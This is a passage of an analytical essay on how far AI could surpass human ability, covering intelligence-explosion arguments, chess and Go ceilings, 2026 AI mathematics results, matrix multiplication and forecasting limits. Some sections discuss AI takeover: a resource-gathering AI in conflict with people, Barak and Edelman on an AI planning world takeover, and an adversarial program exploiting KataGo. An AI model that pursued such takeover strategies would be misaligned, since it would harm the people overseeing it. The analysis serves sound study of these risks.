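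Chalmers also distinguishes the ability that improves itself from the abilities people care about. A machine might become much better at programming without becoming much better at science, war or making peace. This is an important gap in the argument, and we can't fill it by showing how high the ceiling is.

### Thorstad's case against explosive growth

In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad attacks the argument for a singularity at its weakest point, the rate of growth. He grants for the sake of argument that general intelligence is a coherent idea and that machines may reach the human level, but denies that there is good reason to expect their intelligence to keep growing at an accelerating rate until it is orders of magnitude above ours. In one of Bostrom's models, for example, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, reaches a thousand times its starting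 level in 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18. Thorstad thinks a claim like this needs extraordinary evidence.

Thorstad's main argument is that good ideas become harder to find, because researchers seem to find the easy ones first. In the 1950s, every billion dollars of drug research (adjusted for inflation) led to more than 40 approved drugs in the United States, and by the 2000s it led to less than one. From 1971 to 2014, the number of transistors on a computer chip doubled about every two years, in line with Moore's law, but the research needed for each doubling rose eighteenfold. Thorstad adds that AI researchers would face the same problem, because the remaining ideas are harder to find no matter who looks for them.

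He also points out that a single slow step can hold up the whole process, and that chip factories, mines and power stations can't all become thousands of times more efficient overnight.

Finally, Thorstad argues that intelligence rises much more slowly than computing power. The number of transistors on the best chips grew 33-million-fold between 1972 and 2022, but few people would say computers became 33 million times more intelligent. He cites a survey by Thompson and colleagues, who found that exponential growth in computing power brought only linear gains in chess and Go ratings, weather prediction and protein folding.

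This last argument depends heavily on the scale. In chess, a player with a 400-point rating lead should score about ten points for every one the opponent scores, and a player with an 800-point lead about a hundred. So when a rating rises linearly, the odds grow exponentially. Chalmers had noted that any measure on which intelligence explodes can be rescaled so that it doesn't. The reverse is also true, so the shape of a curve can't by itself show whether improvements are large or small, which depends on what each one lets the machine do.

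### Whether effort can outrun difficulty

Harder problems don't have to slow progress if the effort applied to them grows faster than the difficulty. Suppose that each doubling of AI's ability takes d times as much research as the one before, but also makes AI do research s times as fast. Each doubling then takes d/s times as long as the last. If the first takes a year, the next few go like this:

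| Difficulty (d) | Research speed (s) | Months for the first four doublings | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 2 | 12, 9, 6.8, 5.1 | Progress accelerates |
| 2 | 2 | 12, 12, 12, 12 | Steady exponential growth |
| 3 | 2 | 12, 18, 27, 40.5 | Progress slows down |

Ideas get harder to find in all three cases, so we can't tell from Thorstad's observation which case we are in. His figure for chips implies a fairly low d. Research effort rose eighteenfold over about 21 doublings, so each doubling needed only about 14% more research than the last. If each doubling had also made researchers more than 14% faster, and physical limits had stayed out of reach, progress in chips would have accelerated. It didn't, because human researchers don't think faster when chips improve. AI researchers would, but it is less clear how much faster, and the figure for chips may not carry over to software.

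*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* supports this reply with data on research effort. It estimates that the world's total research effort grows by less than 5% a year. In early 2025, the computing power available to run AI systems was growing about 2.5-fold a year, and efficiency gains let the same hardware run about ten times as many systems of a given ability each year. Together these trends would increase the number of AI researchers 25-fold a year. At that rate, AI research effort would grow eighteenfold in 11 months, while human research effort on chips took 43 years to grow by the same factor.

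The 25-fold figure is uncertain because it assumes that trends from early 2025 continue until AI matches human researchers and beyond. Part of the growth also comes from companies buying more chips, which power and manufacturing capacity will eventually limit. The same publication projects that effective training compute will grow about fivefold a year over the following decade, compared with more than tenfold before. More AI researchers would also need to run more experiments, and experiments on large AI systems use the same scarce chips that the researchers run on.

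Since then, AI has started to do a substantial part of the work. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that its model Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. This confirms that machines can take over AI research quickly, but it doesn't measure how much faster the research goes. If the total amount of work stayed the same, Claude's share took no time and everything else took as long as before, the company would finish 1/(1 − 0.26), or about 1.35, times as fast. The speedup could be larger if AI also did research that nobody would otherwise have tried, or smaller if people had to check its work. By the same formula, a 90% share would make research ten times as fast and a 99% share a hundred times as fast, so the speedup would depend mostly on the last few tasks that only people can do.

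Thorstad's argument is strongest against an explosion that takes days or months, and much weaker against the claim that AI will eventually far surpass people. He notes that intelligence that doubled every two years would take twenty years to grow a thousandfold, which he considers too slow to count as an explosion. That would still be fast enough to change human destiny. But a slower rise would improve people's chances of staying in control because, as Thorstad points out, it gives rival projects time to catch up and everyone else time to react before any single system can dominate.

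## Games and mathematics, where performance can be checked

Physical limits leave machines much room to improve, but we can't infer from those limits how far people fall short of the best possible performance on a particular task. In games and mathematics we can measure at least part of that shortfall, because a game has a winner and a proof is either valid or invalid.

### Chess, draughts and perfect play

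Chess players compare their strength with a rating system devised by the physicist Arpad Elo. If player A has the rating R_A and player B has R_B, then A's expected score per game, with a draw counting as half a point, is

E = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400)).

Under the Elo formula, players with equal ratings each have an expected score of 0.5 per game. A lead of 400 rating points raises the stronger player's expected score to 1/(1 + 0.1) = 0.91, and a lead of 800 raises it to 1/(1 + 0.01) = 0.99. The best human players are much closer in rating. When Gukesh Dommaraju began defending the world title against Javokhir Sindarov in November 2026, Kommersant's *Без сомнений в узбеке* gave their ratings as 2,710 and 2,782 and called the gap huge. A 72-point lead gives an expected score of 0.60 per game, or about 8.4 points over the 14-game match.

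The gap between the best human and the best chess programs, known as engines, is more than ten times as wide. *Siêu máy chấp mã, thua Đại kiện tướng cờ vua*, a VnExpress report from January 2025, puts the open-source engine Leela above 3,600, about level with Stockfish, the strongest engine. It puts Magnus Carlsen at 2,833, and *Challengers and challenges* (Paine, 2026) reports that he was still the highest-rated human in April 2026. With a deficit of 767 points, Carlsen could expect to score about 1.2 points in 100 games, though this is a rough figure because engine ratings come mostly from games against other engines.

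Nobody knows how much better than today's engines a chess player could be. Around 2011 the computer scientist Kenneth Regan, who rates players by comparing their moves with an engine's choices, estimated that flawless play would rate about 3,600. Engines have since reached that rating and new versions still beat old ones, so the estimate was probably too low. His method can't detect the mistakes of the engine it uses for comparison. But the best engines draw nearly all their games from the normal starting position, and organisers of engine tournaments have to use openings that favour one side to get decisive results. If perfect chess is a draw, as most experts believe, then the most any player can average against a flawless opponent is half a point a game. Engines may already be close to that ceiling, while Carlsen could expect only about 0.01 points a game even against Leela.

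Programmers have worked backwards from every possible checkmate and now know, rather than estimate, the correct result of every chess position with seven or fewer pieces. One of these positions is a forced win that takes 549 moves. Such calculations have also exposed some old mistakes. In 1851 two chess writers, Kling and Horwitz, published a position in which a lone knight seemed to hold out against two bishops, and players believed them for more than a century. In 1983 Ken Thompson's computer analysis showed that the bishops win, though it can take as many as 66 moves.

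Thompson had already tested the grandmaster Walter Browne, one of the strongest players in America, on queen against rook, a four-piece ending that players considered routine. Browne bet that he could win it within the 50 moves that the rules allow, against a computer that defended perfectly. The starting position could be won in 31 moves, but Browne ran out of moves and lost the bet. After studying the ending for a couple of weeks, he tried again and won on the 50th move, nearly 20 moves later than necessary.

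The sceptics have a much better case in draughts (checkers), which is a simpler game. In 2007 Jonathan Schaeffer's group at the University of Alberta proved that perfect play by both sides leads to a draw, after computers had worked on the problem on and off for 18 years. The best human player, Marion Tinsley, had lost only a handful of games in over 40 years. In 1992 he beat Schaeffer's program, Chinook, with four wins, two losses and 33 draws. Two years later they drew six games in a row before illness forced Tinsley to withdraw. Chinook was not yet perfect, but these results suggest that a perfect player would have drawn with Tinsley most of the time, and so that one person, working alone and without tools, came close to the ceiling.

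Draughts has about 5 × 10²⁰ possible positions, so a task can be far too big for anyone to search and still leave the best human almost no room to improve. We therefore can't tell how much room a task leaves by counting possibilities. Experts haven't been good at judging this either. *AI is not normal technology* gives the example of the chess master David Levy, who had won a bet that no computer would beat him by 1978, and who predicted in 1996 that Garry Kasparov would beat IBM's Deep Blue by six games to nil. Kasparov won that match 4–2 and lost the rematch a year later.

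### Go, and the hole in a superhuman program

In Go, the weaker player can receive handicap stones, which are free moves at the start. Professionals used to guess that they would need about three to play on equal terms with "the god of Go", a perfect player. Against real engines they seem to need two or three. In January 2018 Tencent's program Fine Art gave two stones to Ke Jie, then the world's top-ranked player, and won. Lee Sedol, who had lost to DeepMind's AlphaGo in 2016, split two games with a two-stone handicap against the Korean program HanDol in 2019. Since these programs aren't perfect, the gap between top professionals and perfect play must be at least as large.

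A two-stone gap is small in one sense, but the stronger player wins nearly every even game. AlphaGo Zero, which taught itself from the rules alone, won 100 games to nil against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated Lee.

Minkyu Shin and colleagues used an engine to grade 5.8 million moves that professional Go players had made since 1950. The quality of the moves changed little for more than six decades, then rose soon after AlphaGo appeared. Human players improved once they could learn new ideas from machines, so the long plateau was not the limit of what people could do or of what the game allowed, though an observer in 2015 might easily have mistaken it for either.

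Superhuman Go programs also have weaknesses that no strong human would have. In 2022 Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained a program solely to beat KataGo, the strongest open-source Go engine. It won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at a superhuman setting, although amateurs could easily beat the attacking program. It usually won by getting KataGo to build a ring of stones around a small enemy group and then surrounding the ring, which KataGo evaluated as safe until it was too late. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur on the team, learned the method and won 14 of 15 games against a KataGo-based program without a computer's help. The team later tested three kinds of defence, and newly trained attackers got past all of them.

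A machine can be far better than people at nearly everything a task normally involves and still lose to a person who knows how to exploit a weakness. This is limited comfort to anyone who expects to have to resist a superintelligence, because people had played against such programs for years without noticing the weakness. A computer found it by playing an enormous number of games against a copy of the target, and people facing a hostile system might have no copy to practise on.

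### How much is a knight worth?

Odds matches come closest to testing the argument from power, the view that resources matter more than intelligence. In these matches, a chess engine starts with a piece missing. VnExpress describes a January 2025 match in which the engine Leela played without a knight against the American grandmaster Joel Benjamin, who was 60 and rated 2,473. Benjamin won 4.5–3.5 with an hour per game plus 30 seconds per move, while Leela always moved at once.

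Benjamin won the first two games by aiming for blocked, symmetrical pawn positions, in which engines have long been weaker. In the fifth he overlooked a move and lost a piece, which let Leela win. After that he played for safety and twice agreed to repeat moves for a draw when he was ahead. In one of those games Leela could have forced a draw, but played an inferior move that kept a win possible.

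By a rough calculation, Leela's score of 4.5 out of 8 corresponds to a lead of about 44 rating points, so without a knight it performed like a player rated about 2,430. Its rating with a full set of pieces is above 3,600, so the missing knight lowered its performance by nearly 1,200 points. A knight is worth 3 of the 39 points in a full set, by the usual count of nine for a queen, five for a rook, three for a bishop or knight and one for a pawn. This 8% advantage in material was enough to cancel a gap in skill that would otherwise have left Benjamin with roughly one point in 700 games. Eight games is a very small sample, but one different result would have shifted the estimate by only around 90 points, far less than the 1,200-point drop.

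That is good evidence for the sceptic, since a modest advantage in resources can offset an enormous advantage in skill. But this happens only if the person has time to think and knows how to use the extra material. Leela beat another grandmaster, Awonder Liang, 9.5–4.5 at knight odds in faster games. The program's skill at playing with a handicap also matters. An ordinary version of Leela lost 3–7 to David Navara at similar speeds in March 2024, before its developers built a version for odds play. A program that expects human errors can pick the moves most likely to provoke them, while one that assumes perfect replies rates most losing moves about the same.

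With a large enough handicap, skill stops mattering. A king and queen can force checkmate against a lone king within ten moves, and a beginner can learn the method in an afternoon. Even a perfect player with the lone king would lose to that beginner every time. But chess players start with a fixed set of pieces and cannot acquire more by trade, persuasion or theft. Outside a game, an AI system that started with few resources might be able to gather more before it came into conflict with anyone.

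### Do games mislead because speed decides them?

Narayanan and Kapoor argue in an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute that games are a misleading guide to superintelligence. They attribute machines' lead in chess to speed, which they think few real tasks require.

After losing to Deep Blue, Kasparov promoted a form of chess in which a person and an engine play as a team. If people lacked only speed, such a team should always beat the engine alone, because the engine would supply the speed and the person the better judgement. At first, the teams did beat engines playing alone. In 2005 two American amateurs with three ordinary computers won an online tournament open to any combination of people and machines, ahead of grandmasters who also had engines. The amateurs were skilled at judging which engine to trust in which position.

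*AI is not normal technology* says that the human in a human-machine chess team became useless around 2013. It gives no match results for that date, but Narayanan and Kapoor agree about the outcome. So the machine overtook its partner in judgement as well as in speed. In correspondence chess, players have days for each move and may use engines. This gives people as much time as they could reasonably want, yet nearly every game at the top level now ends in a draw. With so many draws, it is hard to tell whether people still contribute anything, but there is very little left for them to add.

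The development of chess programs is also evidence that their strength doesn't come from speed alone. When DeepMind's AlphaZero beat Stockfish in 2017, it examined about a thousandth as many positions per second. It won by evaluating positions better. In 2024 another DeepMind group trained a network to choose moves without looking ahead, and it reached grandmaster strength in fast online games against people. But grandmaster strength is well below a rating of 3,600, and rapid search probably accounts for much of the difference.

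*AI is not normal technology* adds two tasks in which people were not held back by slow calculation. One is predicting the shapes of proteins, where, it says, people had plateaued at about 40% accuracy before AlphaFold reached about 90%. The earlier scores came from programs that people had written, not from people working by hand, so the comparison is looser than it sounds. Still, the plateau was a limit of the methods people had found, and proteins turned out to be much more predictable than those methods suggested. The other task is proving theorems, where human experts can spend years on one problem without an opponent hurrying them.

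### Mathematics in 2026

In May 2026 OpenAI announced that a language model had settled Paul Erdős's fairly well-known unit distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* describes the next six months. In September OpenAI solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium problems, each of which has a million-dollar prize from the Clay Mathematics Institute. The question is whether the equations for fluid flow can break down. Kakaes writes in *Transformation* that 10,000 AI agents directed by OpenAI's mathematicians found a case in which they do. In October OpenAI released 706 results at once, which mathematicians now call "The Drop".

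On 20 November, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Alpöge and Claude wrote it in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of an argument. The proof runs to 17 million lines, probably more than all the Lean code that people had written before. Independent groups ran several checking programs on it and confirmed within a day that it is correct.

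Forecasters had not expected this. Understanding AI reports that the mathematician Terence Tao had recently suggested 2050 as a possible date for an AI-assisted proof. Experienced forecasters had given a 10% chance that any other Millennium problem would be solved by the end of the year. People who are so wrong about how soon a machine will surpass them are unlikely to know how close human ability is to a ceiling.

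It is less clear how much of the achievement was beyond human ability. In the announcement quoted in thezvi's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, Alpöge says he had the idea of combining two approaches that worked in a simpler setting, and guided the work to the right comparison. After that, Claude "far outpaced" him. IBTimes Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) adds that some of Claude's steps went beyond Alpöge's command of the subject. This looks like the chess teams of 2005, in which a person still contributed something the machine lacked. Narayanan and Kapoor could reasonably cite this in support of their view, though the chess teams are not an encouraging precedent.

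Alessandro Maria Masullo has also written a draft proof of about 940 pages, by a different route and without AI, but it still has problems and is far from finished. If he or someone else can repair it, the hypothesis was within reach of people working without AI, and the machine's advantage was mainly speed. If not, a system that people had been developing for only a few years solved a problem that human mathematicians had failed to solve for 167 years.

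Whether people can follow these proofs bears on Deutsch's claim that human minds can understand anything. The Oxford mathematician James Maynard points out that nobody yet fully understands the Riemann proof, but only two weeks have passed, so this is weak evidence against Deutsch. He can take more encouragement from an earlier proof, announced by OpenAI on 6 October, of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, a weaker statement that mathematicians had seen as a stepping stone. In Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge*, Jonathan Keating, also at Oxford, says that experts found many familiar ideas in it, which people had toyed with but never managed to put together. Some of the room for improvement in mathematics therefore seems to have been in combining known ideas.

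### Matrix multiplication, from a plateau to a proved ceiling

For most problems in mathematics we can't say how much better anyone could do, but for matrix multiplication we now can. A matrix is a grid of numbers, and multiplying two of them is among the most common operations in computing. The textbook method for two grids of side n takes about n³ steps. Writing down the answer takes n² steps, so no method can bring the exponent below 2. The question is how close to 2 it can get.

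Volker Strassen made the first improvement in 1969. The textbook method uses eight multiplications to multiply two 2-by-2 grids, and Strassen found a way to use seven. The entries can themselves be grids, so his method works at every scale. Doubling the side then multiplies the work by about seven instead of eight, which lowers the exponent to log₂ 7, or about 2.81.

By 1990 the best known upper bound on the matrix multiplication exponent was 2.3755. Over the next 36 years, researchers lowered it by only about 0.004. The latest reduction, to 2.371177, came in August 2026, when *Improving the matrix multiplication exponent with modern optimization and AlphaEvolve* (2026) used a Google AI system to tune the established method. Many mathematicians hoped that the true value was 2. According to Quanta Magazine's *Matrix Multiplication Inches Closer to Mythic Goal* (2021), opinions on the matter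 came down to a sense of how the world should be.

In October alone, OpenAI's model lowered the exponent of matrix multiplication to 9/4, or 2.25, a drop about 28 times as large as the total reduction people had achieved since 1990. On 24 November the company released a proof that no method can achieve a lower exponent. Maier (2026) explains in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* that this disproves the old conjecture that multiplying matrices takes little more computation than writing them down.

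For grids with a million rows and a million columns, the exponents give these figures, if we ignore constant factors and assume a computer that does a trillion operations a second.

| Method or bound | Exponent | Operations | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Textbook | 3 | 10¹⁸ | 11.6 days |
| Strassen, 1969 | 2.807 | 7.0 × 10¹⁶ | 19 hours |
| Best before October 2026 | 2.371177 | 1.7 × 10¹⁴ | 2 minutes 49 seconds |
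| OpenAI, and the proved minimum | 2.25 | 3.2 × 10¹³ | 32 seconds |
| The value many hoped for | 2 | 10¹² | 1 second |

Before October, the calculation could still be made 5.3 times faster, from 169 seconds down to 32. Measuring against an exponent of 2 would have suggested a factor of 169, overestimating the room for improvement by a factor of about 32. As with the weighted coin, the perfect score was well beyond the attainable ceiling. People working by themselves had already made the calculation almost 6,000 times shorter than the textbook method, so the best of them had already made most of the possible improvement, though they had not reached the ceiling.

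The new algorithm's constant factors, however, are enormous. In *Matrix Multiplication from Polynomial Packings*, Pass (2026) calls it "galactic", the usual word for a method that is faster only on absurdly large problems. No real computer will multiply matrices faster because of it. This superhuman theoretical result has almost no practical value so far, which is the kind of gap between intelligence and power that sceptics talk about.

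The key idea is surprisingly simple. Suppose we want to multiply one polynomial A by each of c + 1 others, called P₁, P₂ and so on. That looks like c + 1 multiplications, but we can manage with c. We first form the differences P₁ − zP₂, P₂ − zP₃ and so on, and multiply each one by A. Then we shift each result by one more power of z than the last and add them all up. Everything in the middle cancels, which leaves

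AP₁ − z^c AP_(c+1).

If c is large enough, these two products don't overlap, so we can read off AP₁ and then recover the others one after another. By itself this gains nothing, because each difference is one term longer than the polynomials that went into it. But the sum has a gap between its two remaining parts, and part of one more product fits there. So c multiplications yield c + 2 results, one of them partial.

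Pass shows that by repeating the trick in many variables, one can get as close as one likes to an exponent of

(3/2) × log(1 + 3/(c − 1)) / log(1 + 2/c).

With c = 10 this is 2.367, which already beats every bound from before October. With c = 100 it is 2.261, and as c grows it approaches 3/2 × 3/2 = 9/4. A good school pupil could check the cancellation, and nothing here needs a different kind of mind, yet generations of specialists had missed what followed from it.

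People also caught up quickly. OpenAI's original 13-page proof established the exponent but, as *What the Machine Invented* (2026) explains, gave no method for multiplying matrices of any particular size. Within weeks, Pass had given an explicit algorithm, and so had Shpilka (2026) in *Exposition of OpenAI’s Matrix Multiplication in Exponent 9/4 (and an explicit algorithm)*. *Tensor value and the 9/4 bound for matrix multiplication* (Doğan, Lysikov and colleagues, 2026) then gave a proof for every number system with ordinary arithmetic, whereas OpenAI's had covered only the complex numbers. This fits the idea that following a discovery is much faster than making it.

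During the long plateau before October, gains in matrix multiplication shrank almost to nothing because researchers had nearly exhausted one family of methods. Sceptics often point to shrinking gains as a sign that a limit is near, but in this case a different approach still had plenty of room for improvement. *Multiplying matrices via polynomials* (2026) proved in October that the ingredients of its own version of the new proof could not do better than 9/4 either. This too was only a limit on a method until a separate argument extended it to every method.

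Kasanmascheff's *OpenAI Claims to Have Found the Fundamental Speed Limit of Matrix Multiplication* outlines that argument, which starts from a circuit that checks a list for repeated items by sorting it and comparing neighbours. If the exponent were below 9/4, many such circuits could be squeezed into one, over and over, until the result was smaller than any circuit that does the job can be, so the exponent can't be below 9/4. Scott Aaronson was less surprised by the number than by a proof that the exponent is greater than 2 at all. Two researchers, Or Zamir and Ryan Williams, then noticed that the paper's limit on list-checking circuits answers a question that had been open since the early 1970s. According to Fakti's *OpenAI model solves 50-year-old computer science problem*, OpenAI hadn't announced this result, and Zamir thinks perhaps nobody there had seen its importance.

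The limit applies to a superintelligence as much as to people, but it covers only circuits that use ordinary arithmetic and must compute every entry of the answer exactly. A machine that needed only an approximate answer might get by with less work, and one that found a way to avoid the multiplication wouldn't need to beat the limit.

### Fields without rules or checkable answers

No one will prove a theorem of this kind about diplomacy or running a company, because the rules aren't fixed and people can disagree for decades about whether a decision was good. We can't infer from games and mathematics how much headroom such fields have. Even among games, the headroom ranges from almost none in draughts to nearly all of the available half point in chess.

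Expert confidence and long plateaus misled people about chess, Go and matrix multiplication, where anyone could check the results. We have no reason to trust such evidence more where checking is harder. A sceptic who says that the best diplomats are near the ceiling needs some other argument, as does an enthusiast who says they are far below it.

The methods that produced these results may work less well where performance is harder to check. By June 2024 Leela had played more than 2.5 billion games against itself, about a million a day, and each one ended with a clear result. A proof checker gives a mathematical AI the same kind of feedback. Nobody can fight a million wars to see which strategy works, and a simulated war is only as good as its assumptions. Understanding AI raises the possibility that AI might solve the hardest problems in mathematics, such as the Riemann hypothesis, and still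 struggle to plan a wedding, because that ability doesn't extend far beyond mathematics and programming.

Yudkowsky, whom thezvi quotes, expects the methods behind the proof to make AI very good at anything that one can definitely test, including making better AI. Tests can also show whether software breaks under attack or a chip design runs faster. A limit to testable tasks may therefore not be reassuring, because machines that far surpassed people only at these tasks would still be ahead in some of the fields that matter most for power. Whether that lead would be enough depends on how often the work has to wait for things that can't be tested quickly, such as a new drug's effect on the human body or a rival government's reaction.

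## Forecasting contests and how much of the future can be predicted

Forecasting is one of the few fields close to politics and war in which we can score people and machines on the same questions. We can't run an experiment to find out how a rival government will react, but we can write down a forecast and check it later. Sceptics have also made an unusually definite prediction about forecasting.

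### The prediction and the reply

Narayanan and Kapoor wrote in their 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute that AI "will not be able to meaningfully outperform trained humans" at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections. They had teams of people particularly in mind, and especially teams with simple automated tools. Their reason is that such events have a high irreducible error and that people are already close to it. (They make the same prediction about persuasion.)

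The word "meaningfully" is open to interpretation, and Narayanan and Kapoor admit that they don't know how much allowance to make for minor human weaknesses such as poor calibration. If an AI won only because people were a little overconfident, Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that some training would close the gap. A large and lasting lead over well-trained teams would be much harder to explain that way.

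The AI Futures Project agrees that some error is irreducible but sees no reason to place the limit at the human level. In 1980, professional pundits would have seemed to mark the limit. The psychologist Philip Tetlock then began to score predictions statistically and eventually identified a small group of "superforecasters" who did better than anyone before them. The apparent limit would have been a single superforecaster in 2010 and a team of them without tools in 2020, and it is now a team with tools.

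In a 2015 study cited by Hindustan Times, Barbara Mellers and colleagues found that superforecasters looking 300 days ahead could tell which events would happen as reliably as ordinary forecasters looking 60 days ahead.

People have repeatedly mistaken the best performance so far for the best possible one, as they did in Go. That is a good reason to doubt claims that the current champions are at the limit, but we can't infer from it how much better forecasters could get, because each new champion could be improving on the last by less and approaching a fixed ceiling. The AI Futures Project itself finds a ceiling near present performance more plausible in forecasting than in energy generation, for example.

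### Why a perfect score is out of reach

The usual measure of a forecaster's accuracy is the Brier score. For a yes-or-no question, the forecaster gives a probability p, and o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. The score is

(p − o)²,

averaged over all the questions, and lower is better. Someone who gives an event an 80% chance scores 0.04 if it happens and 0.64 if it doesn't. Someone who always says 50% scores 0.25, and a perfect score is 0.

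Now suppose that, given all the information anyone could get in time, the event has a chance q of happening. A forecaster who says p can expect to score

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = q(1 − q) + (p − q)².

The term (p − q)² is the forecaster's error, and it is zero when p equals q. The term q(1 − q) is irreducible error, which is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21 for the coin that lands heads 70% of the time. The best possible forecaster of that coin therefore scores 0.21, only 0.04 better than someone who always says 50%.

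Trying for a perfect score can make a forecaster's results worse. On 100 independent questions, each with a favourite that has a 90% chance of being right, a forecaster who says 90% every time can expect a score of 0.09, where 0 is perfect. A forecaster who says 100% every time can expect 0.10, and will score 0 only if all 100 favourites turn out to be right, which happens about once in 38,000 attempts.

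Under this formula, fairly large mistakes can also make only a small difference to the score. A forecaster who is 10 percentage points away from the true chance on every question loses only 0.01.

Nobody knows q for an election. A good score can come from a good forecaster or from easy questions, such as whether the sun will rise tomorrow. As the blogger Scott Alexander points out in Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, this means that we can only rank forecasters against one another. We can't tell from the winner's score how far away the ceiling is.

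### Chaos, weather and pinball

We do know that a ceiling exists, because some systems are chaotic, meaning that small errors in them grow exponentially. Suppose that errors in a weather forecast double every two days. An error that starts at size e₀ reaches e₀ × 2^(t/2) after t days, and the forecast becomes useless when the error reaches some size E, after

t = 2 log₂(E/e₀) days.

If forecast errors double every two days, measuring today's weather ten times as accurately extends the forecast by 2 log₂ 10, or about 6.6 days. Measuring it a thousand times as accurately adds about 20 days, and a million times as accurately about 40. The gains are probably smaller in the real atmosphere, because errors in small features such as single storm clouds grow much faster than errors in large ones.

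Weather forecasts become random about 15 days ahead, according to Hindustan Times. In 2025 Trent Vonich and Gregory Hakim tested this limit with GraphCast, a Google DeepMind program that learned to forecast from decades of past weather. They adjusted the starting conditions of each forecast until it fitted the weather that followed. This reduced the average error at ten days by 86%, and the forecasts kept some skill for more than 30 days.

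Nobody could have made those forecasts at the time, because the adjustments depended on later weather. The adjustments helped a different program much less, reducing its error by at most 21%, so some of them probably made up for GraphCast's own faults. Tobias Selz and George Craig had already found that a program of this type failed to reproduce the rapid growth of very small errors, a failure that could make the atmosphere look more predictable than it is. The two-week limit may be too pessimistic, but the GraphCast experiment can't show by how much.

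Pinball is a simpler case. In *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball*, an essay for AI Impacts, Heninger (2023) calculates that uncertainty about the ball's position grows about fivefold each time the ball hits a disk. After 12 bounces, the uncertainty has grown by a factor of 5¹², or about 240 million, so an error the size of an atom has become one the size of a disk. Someone who can locate the ball to within a millimetre can predict its path for about two bounces. Locating it to within an atom's width, which is ten million times as precise, extends the prediction by only ten bounces.

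In *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, Heninger and Johnson (2023) use chaos to question the common assumption that there is "ample headroom" above human ability in almost every field. The limit on prediction they describe applies to any mind that obeys physics, however much memory and computing power it has.

*Chaos alone is no bar to superintelligence* accepts that limit but denies that it would stop a superintelligence from outsmarting humanity. Pinball partly supports this reply. Professional players don't try to follow the ball among the disks, and score mostly on parts of the table where they can predict its path. They also remove the accumulated uncertainty whenever they trap the ball with a flipper. Chaos limits how far ahead anyone can predict a system without intervening, but someone who can keep watching and correcting it needs to predict only as far as the next correction.

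### Whether long plans reward intelligence

Barak and Edelman, in *AI will change the world, but won’t take it over*, apply the same idea to strategy. They argue that extra intelligence helps less as plans get longer, though they accept that AI could far surpass people in many fields, including hacking and parts of science. Simple rules often predict well enough over very short periods, and over very long ones nothing beats a simple rule such as the historical average. Extra skill helps most in between, in what Tetlock calls the "Goldilocks zone".

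Barak and Edelman imagine two companies, one run entirely by AI and another with a human chief executive and AI engineers and advisers. An AI engineer would be much better than an unaided human one, but they expect an AI chief executive to have little advantage over a human with AI advisers. They conclude that an AI with its own plans to take over the world would not have an insurmountable advantage over people whose AI systems worked only on short-term goals.

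Barak and Edelman's evidence includes the scores of Swedish men on army entrance tests. The heads of companies with at least 250 employees scored on average about 0.85 standard deviations above the mean and doctors about 1.2, although the company heads earned three times as much. If fast and accurate thinking were the key to leadership, Barak and Edelman would expect leaders to come from the top 0.1% of scorers, about three standard deviations above the mean.

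The same figures also suggest that intelligence helps leaders, because average scores rise with the size of the company. The heads of companies with 10 to 24 employees scored only 0.4 standard deviations above the mean, and those of companies with 25 to 249 employees scored 0.6 above it. Owners also choose leaders for their contacts, energy and trustworthiness, which makes the comparison with doctors hard to interpret. And like Grace's figures on IQ and income, the scores cover only the human range.

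A reader of the essay objected that an AI would need to find only one long plan that gave it a large advantage, while sceptics have to rule out all such plans. But an AI that couldn't tell in advance which plan would work would have to gamble on one. Another reader denied that scientists and engineers work only towards short-term goals. Richard Hamilton, for example, outlined a way to prove the Poincaré conjecture, a famous problem in geometry, long before Grigori Perelman turned it into a proof.

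A more serious weakness is that long-term success doesn't require long-term forecasts. If one company makes slightly better decisions than its rival and so grows 2% more each quarter, it will be 2.2 times as large after ten years, even if neither company could see more than three months ahead. Barak and Edelman give good reasons to doubt that a superintelligence would win through an elaborate plan made years in advance, but their argument does much less to rule out a win through thousands of short-range decisions, each a little better than its opponents'.

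### ForecastBench and the superforecasters

Until recently, machines were clearly behind the best people at forecasting. According to *AI forecasting in 2026*, superforecasters had a Brier score, where lower is better, of 0.081 on the ForecastBench test in October 2025, and the language model GPT-4.5 had 0.101. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported in July 2026 that several systems had caught up.

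Half of ForecastBench's questions come from regularly updated data, such as share prices and counts of armed conflicts. The other half, called market questions, come from platforms where people bet on events or forecast them. The best system, from the company Cassi AI, splits a question into smaller ones, searches for recent news and combines the forecasts of several language models. Its result was statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters'. If the two were equally accurate, chance would produce a gap at least as large in the same direction 41% of the time. The results of systems from xAI and Google DeepMind were also statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters', though by a smaller margin.

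On market questions, Cassi's system ranked above the superforecasters' median forecast, which no AI system had done before. These questions often concern one-off events, which a machine can't forecast just by looking up how often something has happened. But the institute says the overall results are more consistent with AI matching the superforecasters than with AI being ahead.

In *Not So Fast*, Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' services, objects that the human scores date from July 2024. The institute therefore has to estimate how those superforecasters would have done on later questions, and it admits that the estimate gets less reliable with time. The superforecasters also worked mostly alone and hardly updated their forecasts, whereas controlled trials have found that teams do better than individuals. Good Judgment has an interest in the result, but its objection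 is strong here because Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction was mainly about teams.

Another difficulty is that both the people and the AI systems could see a recent market price. One model's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it saw. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, a pseudonymous analysis, asks how well a forecaster would do by simply repeating the price. The answer is on the Brier Index, which converts a Brier score B into

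(1 − √B) × 100,

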